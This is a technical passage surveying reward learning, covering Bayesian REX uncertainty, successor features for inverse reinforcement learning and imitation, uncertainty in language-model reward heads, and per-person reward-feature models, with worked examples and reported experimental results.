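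In Enduro and Space Invaders, idling doesn't prolong the game, and the idle policy had the lowest 5th percentile from the start. Game length also distorted the predictions in Space Invaders when one of the researchers recorded games in different styles. A game in which the player hid behind a shelter scored 0 but had a predicted mean of 83.0, compared with 56.2 for a game in which the player shot only two columns of aliens and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three styles with the best scores ranked highest.

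The learned reward can also overrate policies trained on it. In 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on a Bayesian REX reward had a 5th percentile of 38.1 and a true score of 649. A policy trained on the true score had a lower 5th percentile, 19.5, but a higher true score, 2,135.

### What the posterior covers

The posterior describes uncertainty about w when the features, β and the length of w are all fixed. As with an unknown temperature, rankings can determine at most the product of β and w. Brown and colleagues set both β and the length of w to 1.

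This convention fixes the scale of the weights, but it also determines how much evidence each ranking provides. Suppose the preferred trajectory's total for one feature is 1 higher than the other trajectory's, and their other totals are equal. The ranking is then e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely if that feature's weight is 1 as if it is −1. If the network had output the same feature on a scale ten times larger, the ratio would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the same answer from the judge would be much stronger evidence. If w could change length, it could compensate for the scale of the features, but here its length is fixed. The width of the posterior therefore depends partly on the feature scale that pre-training happened to produce.

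More generally, a change of feature basis can now affect the inferred reward. The likelihood still doesn't change, but a uniform prior over weight vectors of length 1 stays the same only under a rotation or reflection. Any other change of basis makes some rewards more probable before the algorithm uses any rankings, and it may exclude rewards that the original features allowed.

The posterior includes no uncertainty about φ. Suppose the features are identical in two states, one where the paddle has hit the ball and one where it has just missed. Then for every sampled w,

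w·φ(hit) − w·φ(miss) = 0.

Every sample from the posterior gives the two states the same reward, so the posterior leaves no uncertainty about whether they are equally good. If the true reward lies outside the span of the features, more rankings will narrow the posterior around the best approximation, much as more data did for the misspecified reward in the two-state problem. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if pre-training produced good features, MCMC has mixed well and the rankings are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

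Training several networks separately can capture uncertainty about the features, since each network learns its own φ. Brown and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of five T-REX networks, whose average prediction ranked the idle policy last in all five games. But in Breakout and Seaquest the ensemble tended to give lower totals to longer games, and it rated policy A above the much better D. It may therefore have penalised the idle policy mainly for the length of its games, so this comparison is weak evidence that varying the features helps.

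### Features that lose the ball

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, found that pre-trained features can fail to encode a ball. They worked with demonstrations instead of rankings. Their baseline, CNN-AIRL, is an adversarial method that used no pre-trained features. A convolutional reward network learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to earn the resulting reward. The baseline scored 0 on Enduro, the same as a random policy. Tucker and colleagues attribute its poor results to unstable training and a reward network that overfits, so this score is not evidence about pre-trained features. The score of 0 in Brown and colleagues' ablation is more relevant because the features in that experiment were pre-trained and frozen.

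To reduce overfitting, Tucker and colleagues trained an autoencoder on frames from random play and gave its output to the reward network. They found that standard autoencoders often failed to capture the ball or paddle, which sometimes vanished from the reconstructed image. A ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction error, even though the game depends on it. Their design assigns each pixel to one of a few object types, each with its own typical brightness, and it reconstructed the ball in Pong much more sharply.

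The encoding had a limited effect on play. In Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks, it did not improve the policies, but training the reward network on more data did. In Enduro, agents trained with more data scored some points with or without the encoding, but far fewer than the expert's 400. Tucker and colleagues add that random play is unlikely to reach many important states, and that an autoencoder keeps many visual details irrelevant to the reward.

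### Uncertain last layers in language models

Reward models for language models often have the same structure. A network turns a prompt and a response into a vector z, and a linear head computes the reward w·z. Recent work usually replaces MCMC with a Laplace approximation, which describes the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance is the inverse of

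H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, p is the predicted probability of the observed preference, and λ is the strength of the prior. The standard deviation of the reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this Bayesian linear head with other ways of estimating uncertainty. To save computation, it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as some earlier work does. Because that factor is at most 1/4, omitting it overstates the information in every comparison by at least a factor of four.

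Suppose λ is 1 and the responses in each of 100 comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature and by 0 in the second. With the shortcut, the diagonal entries of H are 101 and 1. One unit of the first feature then contributes a standard deviation of about 0.1, and one unit of the second contributes 1. The uncertainty is larger where comparisons are scarce, as it should be, but a flaw that changes neither feature adds no uncertainty.

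The formula can also include uncertainty that comparisons can never remove. If part of z depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses and cancels from z⁺ − z⁻. Its weight therefore has no effect on which response wins, and more comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty about it. The standard deviation of the difference between two rewards would exclude this uncertainty, but *RewardUQ* builds a separate interval for each response.

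In the experiments, the Bayesian linear head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but its performance depended heavily on the underlying network. It did well on networks already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs, though the posterior doesn't account for any errors left over from that tuning. On general-purpose language models, it did worse than methods that also adapt the features. The study measured only how well the models predict preferences, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates help when a language model is trained on the reward.

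Uncertainty estimates can also help decide which comparisons to collect. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) applied the Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 weights of a reward head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their method samples rewards from the posterior to pick a promising response, then chooses a strong or uncertain response to compare it with. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the comparisons. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy was 59.7%, against 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. After 3,500, it was 63.5% against 54.9%, though this result comes from a single run.

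These results don't show that choosing uncertain rivals helps. With 1,400 comparisons, choosing rivals only for their strength gave 59.3%, almost the same as the best mixture, and with 3,500 it gave the best result. Cercola and colleagues also trained the network's last two layers, about 6 million parameters, so their posterior covers only a tiny share of the trained parameters.

Another use is to make a language model avoid responses whose reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty for this. If the reward of a response has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, training should use

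μ − σ²/(2β),

where β is now the coefficient that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. With β = 0.5, a response with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 gets 0.75, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gets 1.75. The formula assumes an adversary who can make the reward worse but pays for moving away from the estimated distribution. Using the same β for the adversary and for training is a choice Hahami and colleagues make for simplicity.

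The penalty is only as informative as the posterior used to compute it. If a language model produces a response whose flaw is not represented in z, σ stays small and the penalty does not correct for the flaw. Ensembles with separate heads on one frozen network have the same limitation, since every head receives the same z.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of such a response. A reward model scored a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile, although the answer was wrong and did not follow the required format. A separate score for unfamiliar responses flagged it, probably because of the format, so a wrong answer in the right format might have passed both checks.

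Some methods also model uncertainty in layers below the last one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to adapters, small sets of trainable weights added inside a language model. The posterior covers some changes to the features as well as to the head. *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of eight adapters, which did better than the Bayesian linear head on general-purpose models. But training the adapters also improves the features, so this result does not show how much of the gain comes from modeling uncertainty about them.

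## Successor features: separating reward from dynamics

Because Brown and colleagues froze their features, they could evaluate a policy under every sampled reward with one vector of feature expectations. Successor features extend this to individual actions. They predict the features that will follow an action, which w then weights by how much the demonstrator values them. An IRL method can therefore learn about the environment once and reuse the result for each new w, which is a third reason for making the reward linear in φ.

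### Action values from successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of an action as

ψ(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)],

where the agent takes action a in state s and follows a policy π from then on. Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives the policy's feature expectation μ(π). With a linear reward, w comes out of the expectation as before, and the value of the action is

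Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a).

Splitting off the first step gives a Bellman equation:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ψ(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. This is the usual equation for action values, with the features in place of the reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can therefore estimate ψ by moving ψ(s,a) towards φ(s,a) + γψ(s′,a′) after each observed step. Unlike DeepIRL, it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

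For the courier in the park, the last step from the corner to the depot has successor features (0, 1). The first step along the path touches no grass and doesn't reach the depot, so its successor features are (0, 0) + 0.9·(0, 1) = (0, 0.9). Crossing the lawn has successor features (1, 1). The path was the better choice under the weights (−1, 5). If the courier stops minding grass, the weights become (0, 5), and it takes only two dot products to find that the lawn is now better, with a value of 5 compared with 4.5 for the path.

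The courier's example is unusually easy because the courier has no decisions to make after the first choice. In general, ψ is specific to one policy. Take the two-state problem and a policy that always stays where it is. For the indicator of state 2, switching out of state 1 and then following this policy has a successor feature of 9, because the agent arrives one step later and stays forever. If the weight on state 2 becomes −1, w·ψ gives switching a value of −9, whereas an agent that left again at once would get only −0.9. The product is the correct value of the old policy under the new reward, but it isn't the best value the agent could achieve.

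Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies and, in each state, choose the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the resulting policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of any stored policy, where ε is the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gap is at most 2. The agent comes closer to the optimum if it has already solved a task with similar weights.

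### Learning features from past tasks

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, use this structure to infer a new demonstrator's weights from features that an agent learned on earlier tasks. Their method, BASIS, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks that share an environment but have different rewards, which the agent observes. A convolutional network processes the image and feeds two heads, one for φ and one for ψ. Each task k has its own weight vector wₖ. Three losses train the network:

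- a reward loss, which fits wₖ·φ(s,a) to the observed reward;
- a value loss, which fits wₖ·ψ(s,a) to the action values of a soft-optimal policy;
- a consistency loss, which fits ψ to its Bellman equation without changing the φ head.

The value loss conflicts slightly with the other two because soft-optimal values include the entropy bonus, while w times a discounted sum of features contains only reward. All three losses can therefore reach zero together only if the policy is deterministic.

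In the second phase, BASIS receives demonstrations without rewards. It keeps the learned φ and ψ and starts from the average of the task weights. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions likely, assuming that

π(a|s) ∝ exp(w·ψ(s,a)).

The consistency loss keeps ψ consistent with φ. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to w is the successor features of the demonstrated action minus their average over actions in that state, weighted by the model's action probabilities. The φ head no longer changes, but φ itself stays fixed only if the shared convolutional layers are also frozen.

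Pre-training determines which rewards BASIS can infer. If three tasks reward red, orange and green fruit, a demonstrator who gets 0.8 from each red fruit and 0.2 from each orange one has the reward

(0.8w_red + 0.2w_orange)·φ,

which the features can represent exactly. A dislike of puddles may lie outside their span if no task ever penalised puddles. There can also be too many features. With three tasks and ten features, the reward loss constrains only three weighted sums of the features, so a new w may put weight on combinations that no observed reward has trained. Among the rewards in the span, the earlier condition for a single demonstrator still applies: behaviour cannot reveal the weight on a combination that amounts to potential shaping.

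Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a fruit-picking gridworld and two driving simulators, Highway and Roundabout. In the gridworld, each pre-training task involved picking one type of fruit. The new demonstrator had a preference of 80% for red fruit and 20% for orange, and earned a return of 40. The drivers combined a target speed, a following distance and a preferred lane in ways that pre-training had not covered. The study compared BASIS with IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning, which both infer action values from demonstrations, and with a version of BASIS pre-trained on other IRL problems.

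BASIS came closest to the expert's return in all three environments and needed less than a third of the demonstrations to outperform the best baseline. In the gridworld, however, its return was only 25 after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with the expert's 40. On the highway, it kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn.

The error in the predicted reward is more informative about identifiability. In the gridworld, BASIS predicted the true reward better after 100 demonstrations than the other methods did after 1,000. On the highway, its error was lowest after a single demonstration. Since the comparison does not correct for potential shaping, BASIS must have recovered something close to the reward itself. This is probably mostly due to pre-training, which had already fitted the features to real rewards in the same environment, since a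 single demonstration can't reveal much about a driver's preferences.

Removing pre-training or successor features made the results worse in all three environments. Pre-training mattered most on the roundabout, the hardest environment. Without it, the method did poorly there but still matched or beat all three baselines in the gridworld and on the highway. Pre-training also requires someone to design tasks relevant to the demonstrator, which Abdulhai and colleagues name as the main limitation.

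*PsiPhi-Learning* (2021), the forerunner of BASIS, trains φ on the demonstrations, with a separate ψ and w for each demonstrator. It fits w·ψ to the demonstrated actions and rearranges the Bellman equation to set φ(s,a) to ψ(s,a) − γψ(s′,a′). This does not resolve the usual ambiguity from potential shaping. Pre-training on observed rewards, as in BASIS, removes this ambiguity to the extent that it keeps shaping terms out of the features.

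### The largest gap between expert and learner

An agent that only needs to perform as well as the expert may not need w at all. For a reward w·φ, the gap in return between an expert and a learner is

w·μ_E − w·μ(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)).

Suppose w can be any vector of length at most B. The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the gap is at most B|μ_E − μ(π)|. The gap reaches this limit when w has length B and points in the same direction as the difference:

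w* = B(μ_E − μ(π)) / |μ_E − μ(π)|.

The largest possible gap is therefore exactly B times the distance between the two feature expectations.

Suppose B = 1, an expert has feature expectation (3, 1) and a learner has (2, 1). The difference is (1, 0), so the gap in return is largest, at 1, under the weights (1, 0). It is 0.6 under (0.6, 0.8) and zero under (0, 1). If the learner also reaches (3, 1), it gets the same return as the expert for every reward in the span of the features, so the match provides no evidence about which of those rewards the expert had.

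The vector w* does not estimate the expert's weights either. If the learner overshoots to (3.5, 1), w* changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), although the expert hasn't changed. When the learner matches the expert exactly, w* has no direction.

The expert's weights become important when the learner can't match the expert. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe an expert who knows which of two doors hides gold and which hides a tiger. Gold is worth 10 and the tiger −100. The learner doesn't know which door is which, but can first listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. Suppose that listening always works, and ignore discounting. If the features count gold, tigers and listening, the options are:

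| Behaviour | Feature expectation | Distance from expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opens the right door | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Learner guesses | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | −45 |
| Learner listens first | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 9 |

Guessing is closer to the expert but far worse. The bound still holds because it covers every w of a given length, including some under which listening is terrible. The learner has to know something about the real weights to choose well.

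Vuorio and colleagues therefore infer a posterior over w, using successor features so that evaluating each new w requires only a dot product, and then plan with the resulting reward. The expert never listens, so the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening. The user has to supply that penalty as a prior.

### Matching without a reward model

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, turn the bound into an algorithm for training a policy. Adversarial methods such as CNN-AIRL train a reward network to separate the expert from the learner. With a linear reward over given features, the separating reward has the formula above, so the algorithm never has to train a reward model. Each round has five steps:

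1. The learner acts in the environment and stores its experience.
2. TD learning updates the network for ψ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the learner's estimated feature expectation from the average discounted features of the demonstrations, which gives the current w.
4. The policy changes so as to choose actions with a higher w·ψ(s,a).
5. A separate loss updates φ.

The method still uses a reward, w·φ, but recomputes it every round and discards it afterwards. If the features depend only on the state, the demonstrations don't have to include actions, so the method can learn from videos or motion capture. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies the same setting in theory, with a learner that receives only the expert's feature vectors.

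The estimate in Step 3 may not measure quite what the bound requires. Let f(s) be the average of ψ(s,a) over the policy's actions. When the terms γᵗ(f(sₜ) − γf(sₜ₊₁)) are summed along a trajectory, everything cancels except f(s₀), so the algorithm can estimate the feature expectation from stored steps anywhere in the trajectory. The cancellation requires weighting each step by γᵗ. If the algorithm instead samples uniformly from 1,000-step episodes with γ = 0.99, the result is close to the average of f over all stored states, not its value at the start. The difference probably matters little for steady running or walking, but it could matter for a task with distinct stages.

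Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with simulated cheetah, quadruped and walker bodies. Each agent received a single expert demonstration and took a million steps in the environment. The networks received measurements of the body, not images, and computed 128 features. The method's average return was 810 over the ten tasks, with ten training runs for each. Three adversarial methods that also learned from states alone averaged 676 (GAIfO), 624 (moment matching) and 613 (OPOLO). Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions, averaged 139, and IQ-Learn averaged 122, although both also received the actions.

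The adversarial methods were also more sensitive to the algorithm that trained the policy. With a weaker algorithm, the average return fell from 676 to 562 for GAIfO and from 624 to 420 for moment matching, but only from 810 to 793 for successor feature matching.

These returns show that the learner imitates the expert well, but they don't establish Jain and colleagues' suggestion that the expert's reward lies in the span of the learned features. A learner that visits the same states as the expert earns the same return under any reward that depends only on the state, including rewards the features can't express.

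### Features that become constant

Successor feature matching trains φ with its own loss in step 5 because training φ to reduce the gap between expert and learner would have a trivial solution, in which φ outputs the same vector c in every state. Every policy would then have the feature expectation c/(1 − γ), and the gap would be zero before the learner had learned anything.

The TD loss for ψ has the same flaw. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, show that constant features satisfy it perfectly. With γ = 0.9, for example, φ = 1 and ψ = 10 everywhere give an error of

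1 + 0.9·10 − 10 = 0.

In a two-room gridworld with images as input, they trained φ and ψ on this loss alone. The cosine similarity between the successor features of different states approached 1, its maximum, and the agent performed poorly.

One remedy is to make φ retain enough information to reconstruct the input. Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, did this for a robot that learned to navigate mazes. A convolutional network computed φ from camera or depth images, and a decoder d tried to turn φ back into the images. The loss for φ was

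(R(s) − w·φ(s))² + |s − d(φ(s))|²,

while a separate TD loss trained ψ. Constant features fail at both parts, because they can neither predict varying rewards nor reconstruct different images. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) attributes the same two-part loss to Kulkarni and colleagues, who also published in 2016. In both cases, the agent observed its rewards. An IRL method that receives only demonstrations can use the decoder but not the reward term.

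Because the features change between tasks, Zhang and colleagues also learned a matrix while training on a new maze. It maps the new features back to the old ones, so that the weights for earlier mazes still applied. Without the matrix, an old weight could multiply a feature with a different meaning, as in the network with two linear heads.

Chua and colleagues found in their experiments that reconstruction and losses that push features to be orthogonal could slow learning. They instead fit w to observed rewards and train the features through the action values w·ψ. Constant features can't satisfy the resulting losses when rewards differ between states. BASIS has similar protection against constant features during pre-training, but this remedy requires observed rewards.

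Self-supervised losses need no rewards. Jain and colleagues compared four of them with random features, which never change, and with adversarial features. Averaging their results by body gives:

| Features trained to | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Separate expert from learner (adversarial) | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
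| Reconstruct the state | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Predict the action taken | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Nothing (random features) | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Reflect the time between states | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

The choice of features matters as much as the matching algorithm. The main result uses next-state prediction features, which did best on the same ten tasks, so part of the method's lead may come from choosing these features after seeing the results. The method would still have beaten the three adversarial baselines on average with reconstruction or adversarial features, but it would have lost to all of them with the other three kinds. Feature collapse can't explain every weak result, because random features vary between states and still did badly on the walker.

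Constant features can also satisfy a loss for predicting the next state's features, rather than the state itself, because the features to predict are always the same. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of prediction to help train an encoder, and rescales each state's features so that their absolute values sum to 1. The rescaling rules out features that are all zero, but still allows features that are the same in every state.

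*SR-Reward* replaces the linear head with the length of ψ, which is learned from the expert's data and serves as the learner's reward. Azad and colleagues interpret this length as a count of the expert's visits, but it also depends on how concentrated the features are. Their encoder produces no negative features, so in a task that never ends, the state entries of ψ always sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9. With two features, a future that always shows the first gives (10, 0), with length 10, while one that shows both equally gives (5, 5), with length 7.1. In experiments on simulated robots, the method was competitive with algorithms that received the true reward, which supports it as an imitation method but not as a way to recover the expert's reward.

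### Choosing features that widen the gap

Adversarial training prevents collapse by reversing the objective for φ. The policy tries to close the gap, while the features change so as to widen it. In the version tested by Jain and colleagues, φ maximises

|E_π[φ(s)] − E_E[φ(s)]|²,

where the averages run over the states that the learner and the expert visit. Constant features give zero, the worst possible score. But doubling φ multiplies the score by four without revealing any new difference, so training must also limit the features' scale. Jain and colleagues needed a gradient penalty and a decaying learning rate to train these features.

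If both w and φ are chosen to widen the gap, their product acts as a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the expert's states from the learner's. This is the basic design of adversarial imitation, which the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes as a way to match distributions of states or transitions. Successor feature matching also chooses the weights to widen the gap and the policy to narrow it, but it solves for the weights exactly. Of w and φ, only φ then needs training, and its loss doesn't have to be adversarial.

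A flexible discriminator is not restricted to a fixed span of features, so matching the expert ensures that the learner does as well as the expert under many more possible rewards. However, we learn even less about the expert's own reward. Once the learner visits every state as often as the expert does, no function of the state can distinguish the two, and the discriminator has no remaining signal to train on.

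As the survey notes, matching states doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. Two cyclists who ride round a track in opposite directions pass through the same positions equally often. If the state records only position, no choice of φ(s) can distinguish them, even if the expert cares about direction. GAIfO can distinguish them because it compares pairs of successive states.

### A policy for every weight vector

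Recent work extends successor features from a few stored policies to a whole family. A behaviour foundation model learns φ from reward-free exploration data and trains a policy for each weight vector w to be optimal for the reward w·φ. The network for ψ also takes w as input, so it can describe every policy in the family. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) treats w as a compact description of the task. When samples of a new reward are available, linear regression on φ is enough to find w, as in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the standard approach described in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

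Many of these models learn their features by predicting which states the agent will visit. The inner product F(s,a,w)·B(s⁺) approximates the discounted frequency of future visits to a state s⁺, relative to how common that state is in the data. If B were constant, the model would predict the same relative frequency for every state, so training on this prediction discourages collapse without a decoder. But a short feature vector can't represent every reward precisely. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls one result of this limit "reward blurring", a loss of spatial precision in the description of the task.

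A demonstration can replace reward samples when inferring w. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) starts from a method that keeps the model fixed and searches, in seconds to minutes, for the w whose policy best reproduces the expert's actions. The paper then makes this method robust to changes such as extra friction by choosing the w with the smallest worst-case imitation error. The simpler of its two versions lets an adversary put more weight on the expert states where the learner imitates badly. In simulations with three different bodies, both versions did substantially better than the original method when the dynamics changed.

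Their theory is little help in deciding how much change to allow. If transition probabilities change by at most ε in total variation, the expert's distribution of states changes by at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing because no two distributions can differ by more than 1. In practice, the user has to choose a smaller limit by judgement. The selected w then depends on that choice as well as on the demonstrations, so it is a setting for robust imitation rather than an estimate of what the expert values.

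## Reward-feature models: shared features and one set of weights per person

BASIS learned its features from several tasks at once, with a separate weight vector for each task. Reward-feature models replace tasks with people. Everyone shares the same learned features, and each person has their own weights. The data are comparisons between a language model's responses, so the method needs neither transition probabilities nor planning.

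### One linear layer on a language model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one), with a linear layer that has a single output. The features φ(x,y) are often the network's final hidden state after it has processed a prompt x and a response y. The reward is w·φ(x,y), where w is the new layer's weight vector. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features and GPT-3 has 12,288 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

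The training data show which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are

w·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)).

If the features are frozen, fitting w is a logistic regression on feature differences. Developers usually train the whole network, however, so the features change too.

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the remaining freedom as an additive constant, but when people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question about tax law changes no comparison. This does no harm when the model chooses between answers to one question, but the rewards can't be used to tell whether the model handles tax law better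 than poetry.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's answers. If the noise can vary between responses, as in the variance-aware model, comparisons no longer determine the reward's scale, just as behaviour doesn't determine it when the temperature is unknown. To fix the scale, the paper adds two anchors, which are the probabilities that a response's utility exceeds two known thresholds. For example, if a normally distributed utility exceeds 0 with probability 93% and 1 with probability 84%, its mean is about 3 and its standard deviation about 2.

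### One weight vector per person

An ordinary reward model averages over everyone who supplied comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that always gives the first answer disappoints the same 49% every time. Their reward-feature model (RFM) instead gives person h the reward

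r_h(x,y) = w_h·φ(x,y).

Training requires the usual comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the rater who made it. Gradient descent adjusts the network and all the raters' weight vectors together. To adapt to a new person, the method freezes the network and fits only w_h to that person's comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues make the reward linear in the weights for several reasons. Adaptation becomes a logistic regression, whose likelihood has a single peak, so it works reliably with little data. Standard linear algebra can improve the training, and designers can add hand-made features such as a safety score. Each feature's contribution to the reward is a single product, which should make the reward easier to interpret.

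Their main reason is that a newly fitted w_h can immediately change the behaviour of the language model that the reward steers. Several methods, including the successor features that Barreto introduced with other colleagues in 2016, can produce a policy for a weight vector supplied only at deployment. However, the first stage is more demanding, because the shared features have to be good enough for people who took no part in training.

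Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to spend a budget of comparisons. If m raters make n comparisons each, the average loss of a fixed model on these data has variance

(V_within/n + V_between)/m.

V_within measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the error from V_within. If V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the budget is 6,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.013 with 60 raters and 0.005 with 600. The error bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a new rater.

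This advice doesn't suit RFM's own training, because the calculation treats the model as fixed, while RFM has to learn a weight vector for every rater. If a rater has made no more comparisons than there are features, and the feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector fits any set of answers perfectly, so the answers provide almost no evidence about whether the features are good. Without some restriction on the weights, RFM needs many comparisons from each rater as well as many raters.

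### Thirteen hidden criteria

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and paired responses, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. The network was Gemma 1.1, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Simulated people judged the responses by 13 criteria that a program can measure, including length, punctuation, alliteration and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each person gave every criterion a weight of 1 or −1, which allowed 8,192 different people, and always preferred the response with the higher weighted total.

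RFM never received the 13 criteria. It learned 32 features from the choices of 60 raters, who liked each criterion with probability 0.7. Barreto and colleagues then tested it on 500 new people drawn in the same way:

| Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model that ignored individual differences was right 62.6% of the time. RFM clearly beat it with ten comparisons from a person but was less accurate with five or fewer. Later methods try to adapt better from very few answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns common starting weights that can be fitted to a new person in one or a few gradient steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses an encoder to infer a probability distribution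 for each user, from which it derives the weights.

Barreto and colleagues also tested alternatives to the linear design. In one, they trained a small nonlinear network on top of a frozen Gemma, together with the new people's weights. Its accuracy was at most 55.4% with ten comparisons per person and 57.1% with 100. They also gave two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a person's comparisons in the prompt, and neither did better than chance. For a simulated person who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with them, so its answers were probably based on its default judgement rather than the examples.

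### Why one head need not produce reusable features

Another test kept the ordinary reward model's features and refitted only its last layer to each new person. With ten comparisons, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as the 62.6% without adaptation. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture the variety of people's preferences.

This could happen because the ordinary model predicts a reward averaged over raters. Raters like each criterion with probability 0.7, so the average weight on each is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average reward is therefore 0.4 times the sum of all 13 criteria, and a network can represent it with a single feature that tracks this sum. If that is the only feature, no new last layer can fit someone who likes long responses but dislikes punctuation, because the feature doesn't separate length from punctuation. A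 single feature fits poorly when the model is trained on many raters with separate weights for each, because different raters need different sums of the criteria.

However, the experiment doesn't prove that the information was missing. The ordinary model had 1,024 features and RFM had only 32. Ten comparisons constrain the weights in at most ten directions, so the criteria may have been present but too hard to find from so few comparisons. Refitting the last layer on hundreds of comparisons per person would help distinguish these explanations.

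Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, provide some evidence that an ordinary model's features can be enough. Their method has almost the same form as RFM, except that each person's weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the experiments, they froze the 4,096 features of an existing single-reward model and used many people's comparisons to learn a linear map from these features to a short list of basis rewards. A new person then needed only one weight per basis reward. The table compares LoRe's accuracy on new people with that of a single reward fitted to the same frozen features:

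| Dataset | New people | Comparisons from each | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The frozen features evidently contained information about individual differences, and comparisons from many people showed which few combinations of features to use. This may not carry over to alliteration and punctuation, since the simulated users in PersonalLLM are mixtures of ten reward models. The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four answers per person. On the Reddit data, the gain fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points when each training annotator supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100.

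### Tests closer to real people

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. These models were trained on people's comparisons, so each one reflects the average preferences of some group. RFM learned its features from all but one and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. In most cases, it matched or clearly beat both the shared reward and the refitted last layer.

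The test used only examples where more than two of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the results apply to contested choices rather than typical ones. Barreto and colleagues expect RFM to have a larger advantage with individual people because averaging within each group has probably removed some of the disagreement, but they did not test this.

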